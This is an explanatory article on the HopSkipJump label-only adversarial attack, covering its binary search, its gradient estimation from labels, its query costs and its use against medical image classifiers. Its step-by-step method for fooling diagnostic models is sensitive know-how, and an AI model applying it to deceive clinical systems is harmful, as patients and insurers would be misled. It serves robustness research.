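# The HopSkipJump attack and medical machine-learning models

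## Adversarial examples and what an attacker can see

HopSkipJump is an algorithm for making a machine-learning classifier err. It alters an input, such as a photograph, until the classifier returns a wrong label, and then shrinks the alteration as far as it can. The attacker needs to see only the labels the classifier returns. Earlier work had shown that this kind of attack was possible, and Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) presented HopSkipJump in *HopSkipJumpAttack* as a way to do it with fewer queries to the classifier. They tested it on handwritten digits and everyday photographs. Other researchers have since used it against medical models, which read scans, heart recordings and patient data.

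An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately changed so that a model gives a wrong answer. The change is called a perturbation. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) dates the first demonstration on convolutional neural networks, the standard models for reading images, to 2013, but notes that some researchers trace the field to attacks on spam filters in 2004. Decision trees and other simpler models are also vulnerable.

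A perturbation of this kind differs from ordinary noise, as a medical experiment shows. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) attacked models that look for spread breast cancer in small patches of lymph-node tissue. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The models' average AUC was 0.87 on clean patches and 0.56 on adversarial ones. When the researchers shuffled each perturbation across the image, which kept its size but destroyed its pattern, the average returned to 0.87. The harm comes from the direction of the change, and the attacker's difficulty is finding that direction.

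### Scores, labels and the boundary between them

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) built a classifier that labels a magnified photograph of a mole "benign" or "malignant". They retrained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on public photographs of skin lesions. The classifier labelled 87.6% of unaltered test images correctly.

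Internally, such a model first takes an image x and computes a score F_c(x) for each class c. The scores are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The label is the class with the highest score. If a photograph gets F_malignant(x) = 0.8 and F_benign(x) = 0.2, the label is "malignant", and it would be the same if the scores were 0.51 and 0.49.

An image is also a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, so it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The decision boundary is the set of points in that space where the label changes. For the mole classifier, these are the points where both scores equal 0.5. For an altered image x′, Chen and colleagues define S(x′) as the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the original class. For the photograph above, S is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The boundary is where S is 0, and an attack has succeeded once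 S is above 0. Someone who sees only labels cannot see the value of S but can tell its sign, which Chen and colleagues write as φ(x′) and which is 1 if the label has changed and −1 if it has not.

That definition fits an untargeted attack, in which any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label, so S is the score of that class minus the highest score among the others. The distinction matters only with more than two classes, since the only wrong label for a malignant mole is "benign" if the model has just those two. Doctors grade diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from 0 to 4. An untargeted attack on a model that returned this grade would succeed if it turned a 3 into a 4, but a fraudster who wanted the eye to pass as healthy would need a targeted attack that produced a grade of 0.

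### How large a change is

Research on adversarial examples mostly uses two measures of how much an input has been changed. The L2 distance is the straight-line length of the perturbation, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value.

An L2 distance means little unless one knows how many values the image has. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels with three colours, or 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388. If values run from 0 to 1, an L2 distance of 3.88 is a root-mean-square change of 3.88/388 = 0.01 per value. Ordinary image files store each value on a scale from 0 to 255, where 0.01 is about 2.6 steps. Chen and colleagues give the same conversion, rounded up, but call the steps "bits".

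The average doesn't show how the change is spread. A perturbation that changes every value by 0.01 has an L2 distance of 3.88 and an L-infinity distance of 0.01. One that changes only sixteen values by 0.97 each has the same L2 distance, but anyone would see the specks. Its L-infinity distance is 0.97, so a low limit on L-infinity would exclude it.

The scale of the values also matters. Bortsova and colleagues used an L-infinity limit of 0.02 on values from −1 to 1, which is again about 2.6 of 255 steps. Finlayson and colleagues also used 0.02 but do not state the scale. If theirs ran from 0 to 1, they allowed twice as much change.

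Neither measure reflects how noticeable a perturbation is to people. Bortsova and colleagues found that perturbations at their limit of 0.02 were almost imperceptible on retinal photographs and tissue slides, but visible, though subtle, on chest X-rays. The paper's first authors made this judgment byviewing a sample of images beside the originals. A radiologist without the original might be better or worse at spotting the perturbation.

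Researchers use these distances in two ways. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2021) fixes a maximum distance in advance and counts an attack as successful if the model mislabels an image within that limit, which yields a success rate. HopSkipJump instead tries to find the mislabelled image nearest the original, so its natural result is a distance.

### Three levels of access

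How an attacker searches for that nearby image depends on what they can see of the model's output. Suppose the original image is the malignant mole with scores of 0.8 and 0.2.

An attacker with access to the whole model ("white-box" access) doesn't need to search for a harmful change. They can compute the gradient, which shows how a small increase in each of the image's values would change the scores. Finlayson and colleagues used projected gradient descent, a standard method that nudges every value toward a wrong answer, pulls back any that has passed the limit, and repeats. They ran it for twenty rounds. Accuracy on the skin images fell from 87.6% to 0%, and the model's average confidence in its wrong answers was 100%.

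An attacker who can see only the model's scores submits the photograph, reads 0.80 for "malignant", alters the image slightly and reads 0.79. The lower score means the change helped, and with enough such comparisons the attacker can approximate the gradient well enough to use it. Each exchange of one input for one answer is a query.

If the attacker can see only the label, the same two queries both return "malignant", so the attacker can't tell whether the alteration helped. *HopSkipJumpAttack* is one of the attacks that use only the label, which are called decision-based, hard-label or label-only attacks. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains that the label usually changes only when an input crosses the decision boundary, so the attack has to confine its search to the narrow region around that boundary.

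An attack that needs only the predicted label can be applied to nearly any system, because a system that returns scores also returns a label, and the attacker can ignore the scores. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) calls label-only access the most limited setting and therefore the most practical one. This doesn't mean that deployed systems generally hide their scores, and some show them. Most of the medical attacks listed in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) assume full access, so medical researchers have tested label-only access the least, even though it may be the most realistic setting.

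Having less access does not always put an attacker in a weaker position in practice. Some defences work by making the gradient useless to compute. Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues point out that an attack that doesn't use the gradient may succeed against such defences where a white-box attack fails.

### Borrowing a gradient from another model

The older kind of label-only attack is the transfer attack. The attacker trains a substitute model for the same task and, with full access to it, computes adversarial examples there instead of searching the target. The attacker then submits these examples to the target, where they often work too, because models trained for the same task tend to have similar decision boundaries.

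Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that the target's labels are enough to train the substitute. Their target, a digit-recognition model that the company MetaMind had trained and hosted for them, returned only labels. They drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, had the target label them and trained a first substitute. Then they made a slightly altered copy of each image, changed in the direction to which the substitute was most sensitive, had the target label the copies, and retrained the substitute on the enlarged set. Each round doubled the set, which reached 6,400 images after six rounds. The substitute classified only 67% of digits correctly, but the target still misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples made with it, and 84.24% of those made with a second substitute that began with 150 images from a standard test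 set.

An attacker can use one substitute model for any number of images. But the perturbations were large, with an L-infinity limit of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 76 steps of 255. A digit stays legible after a change of that size, but the change would be hard to miss on a chest X-ray, where Bortsova and colleagues could see a change of under three steps.

Transfer does work on medical images at smaller distances if the substitute resembles the target closely enough. Finlayson and colleagues used a second model of the same architecture to cut accuracy on skin images to 37.9%, whereas full access cut it to 0%. On retinal photographs, transfer cut accuracy to 0.01%, almost as low as with full access. Bortsova and colleagues objected that this and similar studies had let the attacker train on the target's own data, and they removed the attacker's advantages one at a time. Their retinal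 model had an AUC of 0.94 on clean images. An attack using a substitute with the same architecture, training images and preliminary training on everyday photographs lowered the AUC to 0.00, meaning that the model ranked diseased and healthy eyes in exactly the wrong order. With a substitute of a different architecture, the AUC was 0.24. When that substitute had also skipped the preliminary training, the AUC was 0.86, so the attack nearly failed. Training a substitute of the same architecture on other patients' images weakened the attack substantially in all three specialties they tested.

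An attacker who knows little about a hospital's model therefore cannot count on adversarial examples transferring to it. If one fails, the attacker can only try another.

### Walking along the boundary

Boundary Attack, introduced by Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, does not need the substitute model. It starts from an image that the model already labels differently from the original and brings it closer to the original while the labels still differ. This reverses the usual order, in which an attack starts from the original image and pushes it towards an error.

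An untargeted attack starts from random static, redrawn until the model gives it a different label from the original image. A targeted attack starts from a real image of the wanted class. For the mole classifier, a real image is the safer choice, because the model might label all static malignant, while a photograph of a benign mole is easy to get.

1. Draw a random direction and take a step that way, of a length proportional to the current distance from the original. Adjust the step so that it runs sideways, leaving that distance unchanged.
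2. Query the model. If the label has gone back to "malignant", discard the step and return to the previous image.
3. If the label is still "benign", take a small step straight towards the original and query again. Keep the new image if the label holds, and otherwise discard it.

The benign mole gradually comes to look like the malignant one, while the model still classifies it as benign. The attack adjusts the lengths of both the sideways and the inward steps as it proceeds. A smooth boundary looks flat close up, and a random sideways step from a point on a flat boundary has about an even chance of landing on either side. The attack therefore shortens the sideways steps if many fewer than half of them keep the wrong label, and lengthens them if about half or more do. It has converged when the inward steps are close to zero.

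On standard image collections, the attack's perturbations were about as small as those from attacks with full access to the model. Brendel and colleagues also ran the attack on two commercial models from the company Clarifai, one for brand logos and one for celebrities' faces. Clarifai supplied a confidence score, but the researchers withheld it from their algorithm. The attack succeeded on these models too, though the perturbations were mostly larger and left a little visible noise in some images.

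On ResNet-50, the attack made an average of 1.2 million queries per image across 20 images, while DeepFool, an attack with full access to the model, needed 7 forward passes through the network and 37 backward ones. The 1.2 million figure is for running the attack until it stops improving, and an attacker who only wants a change too small to see can stop far sooner. In one of the paper's targeted examples, the picture looked clearly like a cat to people after about 10,000 queries, while the model still labelled it a Dalmatian. That is still a lot of queries to send to someone else's server for one picture.

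Step 2 accounts for many of those queries. About half of the sideways steps fail by design, and each failure uses up a query and leaves the image where it was. Boundary Attack counts the failures to set its step length but doesn't keep their directions. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) attributes the attack's poor efficiency to this loss of information. A step that turns the label back to "malignant" shows which way the malignant side lies. Successful steps provide the same kind of information about the benign side, but the attack discards those directions too and draws each new one without using earlier results.

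Brendel and colleagues suggested that a later version of their attack might choose its steps based on recent successes and failures. Some later attacks returned to using substitute models for guidance. Chen and colleagues used only the labels, and their algorithm estimates which way the boundary faces from both failed and successful steps.

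## How HopSkipJump finds an adversarial example, step by step

An attacker who sees only labels is looking for the image closest to the original that still gets a wrong one. Chen and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem. If x⋆ is the original image and x′ an altered one, the attacker has to

minimise ‖x′ − x⋆‖ subject to φ(x′) = 1.

The double bars denote L2 or L-infinity distance. As before, φ is 1 when the model gives a wrong label and −1 otherwise. In a targeted attack, φ is 1 only when the model gives the target label.

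The original image fails the condition φ = 1, because the model labels it correctly. HopSkipJump therefore starts from an image that meets the condition but is far from the original, and brings it closer over a series of rounds. In each round, the attack moves the image straight towards the original until it is almost at the decision boundary, estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary, and steps in that direction into the region of wrong labels. This step usually takes the image further from the original, but the next move straight towards the original normally reaches the boundary at a closer point.

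HopSkipJump, which an earlier version of the paper called Boundary Attack++, moves along the decision boundary as Boundary Attack does. It also keeps only images that the model mislabels, so an attacker who stops early still has an adversarial example, though with a larger perturbation than necessary.

The geometry is easier to follow with two values than with 150,528. Suppose an "image" consists of two numbers, x1 and x2, the original is (0, 0), and the label flips when x1 + x2 is greater than 1. The boundary is then the straight line x1 + x2 = 1. The attack should find the point on this line closest to the original, which is (0.5, 0.5), at an L2 distance of 0.707. The attack starts at (0, 2), where the label is wrong and the distance is 2.

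### Getting a first wrong label

For an untargeted attack, Chen and colleagues blend the original image with random noise and increase the share of noise until the label changes. For a targeted attack, they start from a real image of the target class, drawn at random from the test set. As with Boundary Attack, a real image is the safer starting point for the mole classifier even in an untargeted attack.

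Published implementations differ on this point. Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.robustness.attackers.classification.hop_skip_jump*, a Python version of the attack, doesn't blend. Unless the user supplies a starting image, it tries up to 100 images of pure noise and returns the original unchanged if none gets a suitable label. Someone testing a two-class model this way could easily mistake a failed start for robustness.

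### Binary search to the boundary

Call the current wrong-label image y. In the L2 version of the attack, every point on the straight line between the original and y has the form

(1 − α)x⋆ + αy,

where α = 0 gives the original and α = 1 gives y. The attack queries the point halfway along. If the label there is wrong, the halfway point replaces y as the far end of the line, and if the label is right, it replaces the original as the near end. Each query halves the stretch in which the label must change. The search stops when the stretch is no longer than a threshold θ, measured as a fraction of the starting line, and returns the end with the wrong label. This is x_t, the boundary point for round t.

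In the example, the search runs between (0, 0) and (0, 2). At the midpoint, (0, 1), the sum is exactly 1, so the label is still right. The label is wrong at (0, 1.5), (0, 1.25) and (0, 1.125), so the search converges on a point just above (0, 1). That point is about 1 away from (0, 0), down from 2 at the start of the search.

Each query halves the search interval, so the search reaches high precision in few queries. For the L2 attack, Chen and colleagues set the stopping threshold θ to d^(−3/2), where d is the number of values in the input. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, θ is about 0.000000017, and the search reaches it in 26 queries.

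If the line crosses the boundary several times, the search finds one of the crossings, not necessarily the nearest. It also relies on every answer from the model being right. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) point out in *PopSkipJump* that a single wrong answer can leave x_t far from the boundary.

### Turning labels into a direction

At x_t the model's scores are almost tied, so even a tiny change can flip the label. The attack draws B random directions, u_1 to u_B, each of length 1 and with every direction equally likely. It adds each one to x_t at a small length δ, queries the result, and averages:

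estimate = (1/B) × [φ(x_t + δu_1)u_1 + … + φ(x_t + δu_B)u_B].

These queries are called probes. The attack averages the directions that produced a wrong label with the reverse of those that led back to the right label, so a failed probe is as informative as a successful one.

In the example, four probes around (0, 1) are enough. A small move right or up raises the sum above 1, so φ is 1. A small move left or down keeps the label correct, so φ is −1, and the attack reverses these directions to right and up. The average of the resulting two rights and two ups is (0.5, 0.5), which points away from the boundary at a right angle. This is the direction of the gradient of S, which is 0 on the boundary and positive where the label is wrong. The result is exact because the four directions are evenly spaced, whereas random directions would have given only an approximation.

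Chen and colleagues use B = 100√t probes in round t, so 100 in the first round and 200 in the fourth. They increase the number to make the estimate less noisy as the attack proceeds. The probes in a round don't depend on each other's answers, so the attacker can send them all at once, whereas each step in Boundary Attack has to wait for the previous answer.

A theorem supports the estimate under two conditions. The point x_t must lie exactly on the boundary, and S must be smooth near it, in the sense that its gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. Chen and colleagues then show that the cosine of the angle between the expected estimate and the true gradient, written ∇S(x_t), is at least

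1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S(x_t)‖²).

A cosine of 1 means the two directions are the same. As δ shrinks towards 0, the bound rises to 1, which makes the estimate "asymptotically unbiased" as a direction.

The proof divides the sphere of possible probes into a cap facing along the gradient, an opposite cap, and a thin belt between them. Probes in the first cap always get a wrong label, and those in the opposite cap always get the right one. By symmetry, the sideways parts of these probes cancel on average, leaving only the gradient direction. The bias comes from the belt, where the label depends on the boundary's curvature. The belt narrows as δ shrinks and has no width if the boundary is flat.

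The theorem applies to the expected gradient estimate, which is the average over infinitely many probes. It does not quantify the error in an estimate from a batch of 100 probes, which can point well away from the true gradient, especially for larger inputs.

### How long the probes should be

The bound above multiplies δ by d, so keeping δ fixed would make the guarantee useless as images got larger. Chen and colleagues therefore set δ to the distance between the original image and y, divided by d, where y is the image from which the binary search started.

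The probes must be long enough to cross the boundary, although by the bound alone the shortest probes the computer can represent would be best. Using such short probes is roughly how one estimates a gradient when a function's values are visible. The binary search never leaves x_t exactly on the boundary, but slightly inside the region of wrong labels, up to θ × distance away. If the probes are too short to cross that gap, they all return the same label and their average contains no information about the boundary.

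The probes also cover less of the gap than their length suggests. When the number of input values d is large, a random direction runs almost parallel to the boundary, so a probe of length δ moves only about δ/√d perpendicular to it. This movement has to be comparable to the gap, which is θ × distance. Since δ = distance/d, θ has to be about d^(−3/2), which is why the binary search has to be so fine.

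For the 224-by-224 image and a distance of 3.88, δ is about 0.000026. A typical probe moves about 0.00000007 towards or away from the boundary, and the gap is at most that large.

Such tiny probes work only if the model accepts any fractional value. On the scale of 0 to 255 used in ordinary image files, the probe would change a typical value by about 0.00002 of a step, and saving the image would round away nearly all of that change. Holistic AI uses much longer probes. After the first round, δ is 1% of the distance regardless of image size, and θ is 0.01/√d for L2. According to a comment in the code, this δ follows the program that Chen and colleagues released rather than the formula in their paper. Even these probes would change a typical value by only about a fortieth of a step in the example above, so an attacker who can submit only ordinary image files would probably need still longer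 ones.

Chen and colleagues tested their choice of δ on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs, by comparing the estimates with the model's true gradient. They varied δ from a hundredth to a hundred times the proposed length, at six points between the 10th and 60th rounds. On average, the proposed length gave the estimates best aligned with the true gradient. In this test it was 10√d × θ × distance, which is 10 × distance/d if θ has its stated value. The scaling with d comes from the theory, but the factor of 10 seems to have been tuned.

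### Correcting for lopsided answers

With these settings, the gap left by the binary search can be as large as the typical movement of a probe across the boundary. On a nearly flat boundary, the model would then give the wrong label to about 84 of 100 probes and the right label to the other 16. The plain average would weight all 100 equally, although the 84 provide little information about where the boundary is.

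The attack therefore subtracts the average label, called the baseline, from each label before weighting the directions:

estimate = (1/(B − 1)) × [(φ_1 − φ̄)u_1 + … + (φ_B − φ̄)u_B].

Here φ_1 is the label from the first probe and φ̄ is the average of all B labels. With 84 labels of 1 and 16 of −1, φ̄ is 0.68. Subtracting it gives each label of 1 a weight of 0.32 and each label of −1 a weight of −1.68. Random directions cancel out in the long run, so the subtraction doesn't change the expected estimate. But it removes much of the chance variation in a single batch, because the sum of the squared weights, which roughly determines that variation when there are many dimensions, falls from 100 to about 54.

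Chen and colleagues prove that the baseline lowers the variance whenever the expected average label is far enough from zero. The required distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√B as the batch size B grows. If the probes split almost evenly, the guarantee does not apply, but there is also little need for it. In the CIFAR-10 test, the baseline improved the estimates most where δ was badly chosen and the labels were most uneven.

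Subtracting the average label doesn't help when every probe in a batch returns the same label, because only zeros would remain. In that case, Holistic AI's code takes the plain average of the probes, so it steps in a more or less random direction.

### Choosing the length of the step

The attack scales the estimate to length 1, which gives a direction v_t, and moves from x_t to

y = x_t + ξ_t v_t, with ξ_t = ‖x_t − x⋆‖/√t.

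The first step is as long as the current distance from the original, and the fourth is half as long as the distance at that point. The attack queries the model with y before accepting it. If the label is correct again, because the boundary curves or the estimate was poor, the attack halves ξ_t and queries again until the label is wrong. A short enough step always gives a wrong label, since x_t itself is on the wrong-label side. The next round then begins with a binary search between the original and the new y. After the last round, the attack runs one more binary search and returns the result.

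The table follows the two-number example, assuming that every direction estimate is perfect and that the binary search stops exactly at the boundary.

| Round | Boundary point | Distance from original | Step length | Point after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | (0.707, 1.707) |
| 2 | (0.293, 0.707) | 0.765 | 0.541 | (0.676, 1.090) |
| 3 | (0.383, 0.617) | 0.726 | 0.419 | (0.679, 0.914) |
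| 4 | (0.426, 0.574) | 0.715 | 0.357 | (0.679, 0.826) |

In the first round, the step adds 0.707 to each number, which moves the point to a distance of 1.848 from (0, 0). The two numbers now add up to 2.414, so dividing both by 2.414 gives the point where the line back to (0, 0) crosses the boundary. Round 2 starts from this point, (0.293, 0.707). Over the rounds, the distance of the boundary point approaches its minimum of 0.707, and most of the decrease comes in the first round.

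An attacker who knew that this boundary was flat could reach (0.5, 0.5) in round 1 by moving from the original in the estimated direction, (1, 1), which is already exact. On a real model, the estimate describes the boundary only near x_t, and the boundary's orientation may differ elsewhere. HopSkipJump therefore takes a limited step in the estimated direction and then uses binary search to locate the boundary.

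Even for a limited step, the estimated direction may not be the best choice. *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks* (2021) considers the semicircle of points around x_t that a step of fixed length could reach on the wrong-label side. It picks the point where a line from the original just touches the semicircle, and argues that this line meets the boundary closer to the original than the line HopSkipJump follows.

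### What the attack converges to

Chen and colleagues derive the step length from a convergence theorem about the angle between the line from the original to x_t and the gradient at x_t. In the example, this angle is 45 degrees in round 1, then 22.5, 13.2 and 8.4. When it reaches zero, the line from the original meets the boundary at a right angle, and moving slightly along the boundary no longer noticeably shortens the distance. x_t is then a stationary point of the optimisation problem.

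The theorem shows that the L2 attack converges to a stationary point under several conditions. The classifier must have two classes, and S must be twice differentiable, with a gradient that changes at a limited rate and never comes close to zero on the boundary. The step length must be the current distance times t^(−q), for a suitable q. Most importantly, the attacker must know the true gradient.

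The proof compares the distances in successive rounds. A poorly aligned point allows a large reduction, as in the first round of the example, where the distance falls by 23%, compared with less than 2% in the third. The distance cannot shrink to zero because the original is not on the boundary, so reductions as large as the first cannot continue indefinitely, and the alignment has to improve.

This theorem does not cover HopSkipJump as an attacker would run it. Chen and colleagues say that their convergence analysis assumes access to the gradient, but an attacker sees only labels and has to work with a noisy estimate. The result about the probes concerns their expected direction at an exact boundary point, and Chen and colleagues do not combine it with the theorem to prove that the full algorithm converges. The algorithm also sets its step length with q = 1/2, an endpoint that the theorem's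 range excludes.

The evidence for this step length is therefore mostly experimental. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues compared dividing the distance by √t with dividing it by t, not dividing it at all, using a constant length, and trying many lengths in each round. Dividing by √t worked best. Trying many lengths used extra queries at first but eventually converged at a similar rate, and constant lengths did badly. The attack also worked on a random forest, a model made of many decision trees that has no useful gradient, so the smoothness conditions seem to matter less in practice than in the proofs.

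A stationary point need not be the nearest wrong-label point. Suppose that in the two-number example the label also flips when x1 is less than −0.6. The nearest error is then at (−0.6, 0), 0.6 from the original. Starting from (0, 2), the attack would still go through the same rounds and settle near (0.5, 0.5), 0.707 from the original. It never queries the other side of the original, so the labels it receives contain no information about the closer error there.

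Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a targeted attack may get trapped in a bad local minimum because it starts from an arbitrary image of the target class. *EvolBA* (2024) gives the more general reason that HopSkipJump searches only the boundary near its current point. Once such an attack is stuck, more queries may not help.

The clearest evidence of how much the starting point matters comes from Sign-OPT, a closely related attack that is also decision-based. *BOSH* (2019) ran Sign-OPT from about 400 random starting points against a model for handwritten digits, and the final L2 distances varied widely. The paper attributes this to decision-based attacks moving only along the boundary, whereas white-box attacks such as C&W can also move through the regions on either side.

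*Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023) uses the distances HopSkipJump finds to guess whether an image was part of a model's training data. It found that distances from the untargeted attack were unstable, mainly because they depended on which wrong class the attack ended up in. The paper therefore runs a targeted attack towards each wrong class and keeps the smallest distance. On CIFAR-10, this brought the distance for every image tested to within 10% of the minimum, but it requires a full attack for each class. It doesn't help with a classifier that has only "benign" and "malignant" classes, because there is only one wrong class and the attacker can only try different starting images.

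The distance HopSkipJump returns is an upper limit on the distance to the nearest input that the model misclassifies. In a robustness test, a large distance may mean that the model is robust, or that the attack started in the wrong place or stopped too early.

### The L-infinity version

Boundary Attack was designed only for L2 distance. HopSkipJump can also minimise the largest change to any single input value, using the same rounds as for L2 distance but with two changes to the geometry.

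In the L-infinity version, the attack keeps only the sign of each entry in the direction estimate and moves every value up or down by the same amount, ξ_t. Changing every value adds no distance, because the L-infinity distance is the same whether one value changes by 0.02 or all of them do. Chen and colleagues chose signs because they make the attack converge faster in practice, as they had in earlier white-box attacks.

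The L-infinity version also returns to the boundary differently, by clipping. For a limit c, it moves any value that differs from the original by more than c back until it differs by exactly c, and leaves the rest unchanged. Moving in a straight line towards the original would shrink all the changes in proportion, including small ones that don't affect the L-infinity distance. The attack uses binary search to find the smallest c at which the label is still wrong.

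In the two-number example, clipping (0, 2) leads to (0, 1), at an L-infinity distance of 1. The next step adds 1 to both numbers, giving (1, 2). Clipping at any c up to 1 now gives (c, c), and the label is wrong as long as 2c is greater than 1. The search therefore arrives at (0.5, 0.5), at the minimum L-infinity distance of 0.5. One round is enough here only because both numbers count equally in determining the boundary.

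The probe length is again distance/d, now with the L-infinity distance, but the binary search has to be finer. Chen and colleagues give one formula for both versions, θ = d^(−q−1), where q is 1/2 for L2 and 1 for L-infinity. This q is unrelated to the exponent in the step length. A gap's L2 length can be up to √d times its L-infinity length, so θ has to shrink by the same factor. For the 224-by-224 image, θ becomes d^(−2) and the search takes 35 queries instead of 26. The convergence theorem applies only to the L2 version.

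### What later attacks kept

Averaging random directions according to their labels has stayed in use longer than the rest of the algorithm. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still does this, but with a generator, a model that turns a short list of numbers into an image. The attack adds the difference between two generated images to the original. It changes the short list at random and averages those changes by label, as HopSkipJump does with changes to pixels. The average has far fewer dimensions to cover, but the attacker needs a suitable generator.

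Other attacks keep the estimate but use it differently. TtBA combines the estimated direction with the current perturbation and checks the curvature of the boundary to get out of local minima. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* describes TtBA as more efficient than earlier attacks of this type. A separate family avoids the estimate to save queries. OPT, the first of these, measures how far one must move from the original in a given direction before the label changes, and searches for the direction with the shortest distance. RayS, which *GuidedRay* (2026) describes as a discrete search, does this for L-infinity by trying combinations of plus and minus signs.

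## How many queries the attack needs, and what raises or lowers the number

HopSkipJump has no set endpoint, because further rounds usually shrink the perturbation a little more. The attacker stops when the perturbation is small enough or the query budget runs out. A query count therefore means little unless it is reported with the size of the perturbation reached.

Chen and colleagues' settings determine how many queries a given number of rounds takes. Ten rounds of the L2 attack on a 224-by-224 colour image take a little over 2,500 queries, plus those used to find the first wrong label. Round t uses 100√t probes, rising from 100 in the first round to 316 in the tenth, for a total of about 2,250. The attack also runs eleven binary searches of 26 queries each, one per round and one at the end. Checking the label after each step adds at least ten more queries.

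Nearly 90% of these queries are probes. Because the batches grow, later rounds use more queries than early ones. By the same calculation, 1,000 queries are enough for about 5 rounds, 5,000 for 16 and 20,000 for 42. When Chen and colleagues wrote, Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, ten rounds would take less than a minute and a half, and the 1.2 million queries that Boundary Attack used to converge would take about eleven hours.

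### The 2019 measurements

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on four standard image collections. Three contain small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (photographs in 10 and 100 classes). From each of these, they drew 1,000 test images that the model labelled correctly. The fourth, ImageNet, has photographs in 1,000 classes. They used only 100 of its images, from ten classes and scaled to 224 by 224 pixels, and one model, a ResNet-50. Every attack had at most 25,000 queries per image, and in the targeted tests all the attacks started from the same image. The table gives the median L2 distance on ImageNet.

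| Attack | Goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | Untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Boundary Attack | Untargeted | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| OPT | Untargeted | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| HopSkipJump | Targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |
| Boundary Attack | Targeted | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| OPT | Targeted | 84.38 | 71.83 | 53.78 |

For an image of this size, a distance of 9.75 means that each value changes by about 6 of 255 steps (root mean square), and 0.84 means about half a step. For both goals, HopSkipJump got closer to the original in 5,000 queries than Boundary Attack did in 20,000, so it needed about a quarter as many. The difference nearly disappears when the task is small and the query budget is large. On the digits, the median untargeted distances after 1,000 queries were 2.46 for HopSkipJump and 6.14 for Boundary Attack, but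 after 20,000 they were 1.48 and 1.50.

On ImageNet, the targeted attack's median distance after 20,000 queries was still larger than the untargeted attack's after 1,000, so the targeted attack needs at least twenty times as many queries to reach that distance. Chen and colleagues concluded that an imperceptible targeted example on ImageNet takes tens of thousands of queries.

"HopSkipJumpAttack: A Query-Efficient Decision-Based Attack" also compares HopSkipJump with C&W, a white-box attack. On CIFAR-10, C&W's targeted examples had an average distance of 0.33, and targeted HopSkipJump came close to that with 5,000 to 10,000 queries. On ImageNet, C&W's targeted examples had an average distance of 0.96, which targeted HopSkipJump did not match within 25,000 queries. Untargeted HopSkipJump matched it with 10,000 to 15,000 queries, but its goal was easier.

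HopSkipJump's inventors ran these tests themselves, and they ran each rival attack with the settings suggested in its published code. None of the images was medical.

### Why a larger input costs more

HopSkipJump levelled off sooner on the digits than on the larger images, and on ImageNet it was still improving when the query budget ran out. Chen and colleagues conjectured that the number of queries depends on the input's size and the smoothness of the boundary. They also state that the number of queries grows only logarithmically with the number of input values. That is true of the binary search, which takes 12 queries for a heartbeat recorded as 187 values and 26 for the image, but the number of probes must grow faster if they are to point in a useful direction.

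A short calculation, not in the HopSkipJump paper, shows how quickly the estimated direction gets worse. Suppose the boundary is flat and x_t lies exactly on it. Each probe has length 1 in d dimensions, so its component in any one direction is typically about 1/√d. Multiplying each probe by its label makes its component along the true direction positive, whichever side of the boundary it landed on. The average of that component, which is the signal, is about √(2/(πd)), and averaging over B probes leaves it unchanged.

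The rest of each probe points sideways at random and has a length of nearly 1. Averaging B independent sideways parts leaves a remainder of length about 1/√B, which is the noise. The ratio of signal to noise is then

R = √(2B/(πd)),

and the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true direction is about R/√(1 + R²). A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and reaching it takes B = πd/6 probes, or roughly one probe for every two input values.

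| Input | Values (d) | Cosine with 100 probes | Probes for a cosine of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of patient data | 20 | 0.87 | 10 |
| Single heartbeat | 187 | 0.50 | 98 |
| MNIST digit | 784 | 0.27 | 410 |
| CIFAR photograph | 3,072 | 0.14 | 1,600 |
| 224-by-224 colour image | 150,528 | 0.02 | 79,000 |

The first batch of 100 probes therefore gives an attacker a useful direction for the heartbeat, but the direction it gives for the image is almost perpendicular to the correct one. Estimating the image's direction to within 60 degrees would take more than three times the entire query budget of the 2019 tests.

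HopSkipJump still works on large images because it starts far from the original. On a flat boundary, a full-length first step with a cosine of 0.02 brings the next boundary point closer only if the current point is more than about 20 times as far from the original as the nearest boundary point. With a cosine of 0.5, a ratio of 1.3 is enough. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* measured an average L2 distance of about 49 for starts from random noise against a ResNet-50, nearly 60 times the 0.84 that Chen and colleagues eventually reached, so even a very poor direction helps at first. As the image gets closer, the attack needs the larger batches and shorter steps of the later rounds to keep improving.

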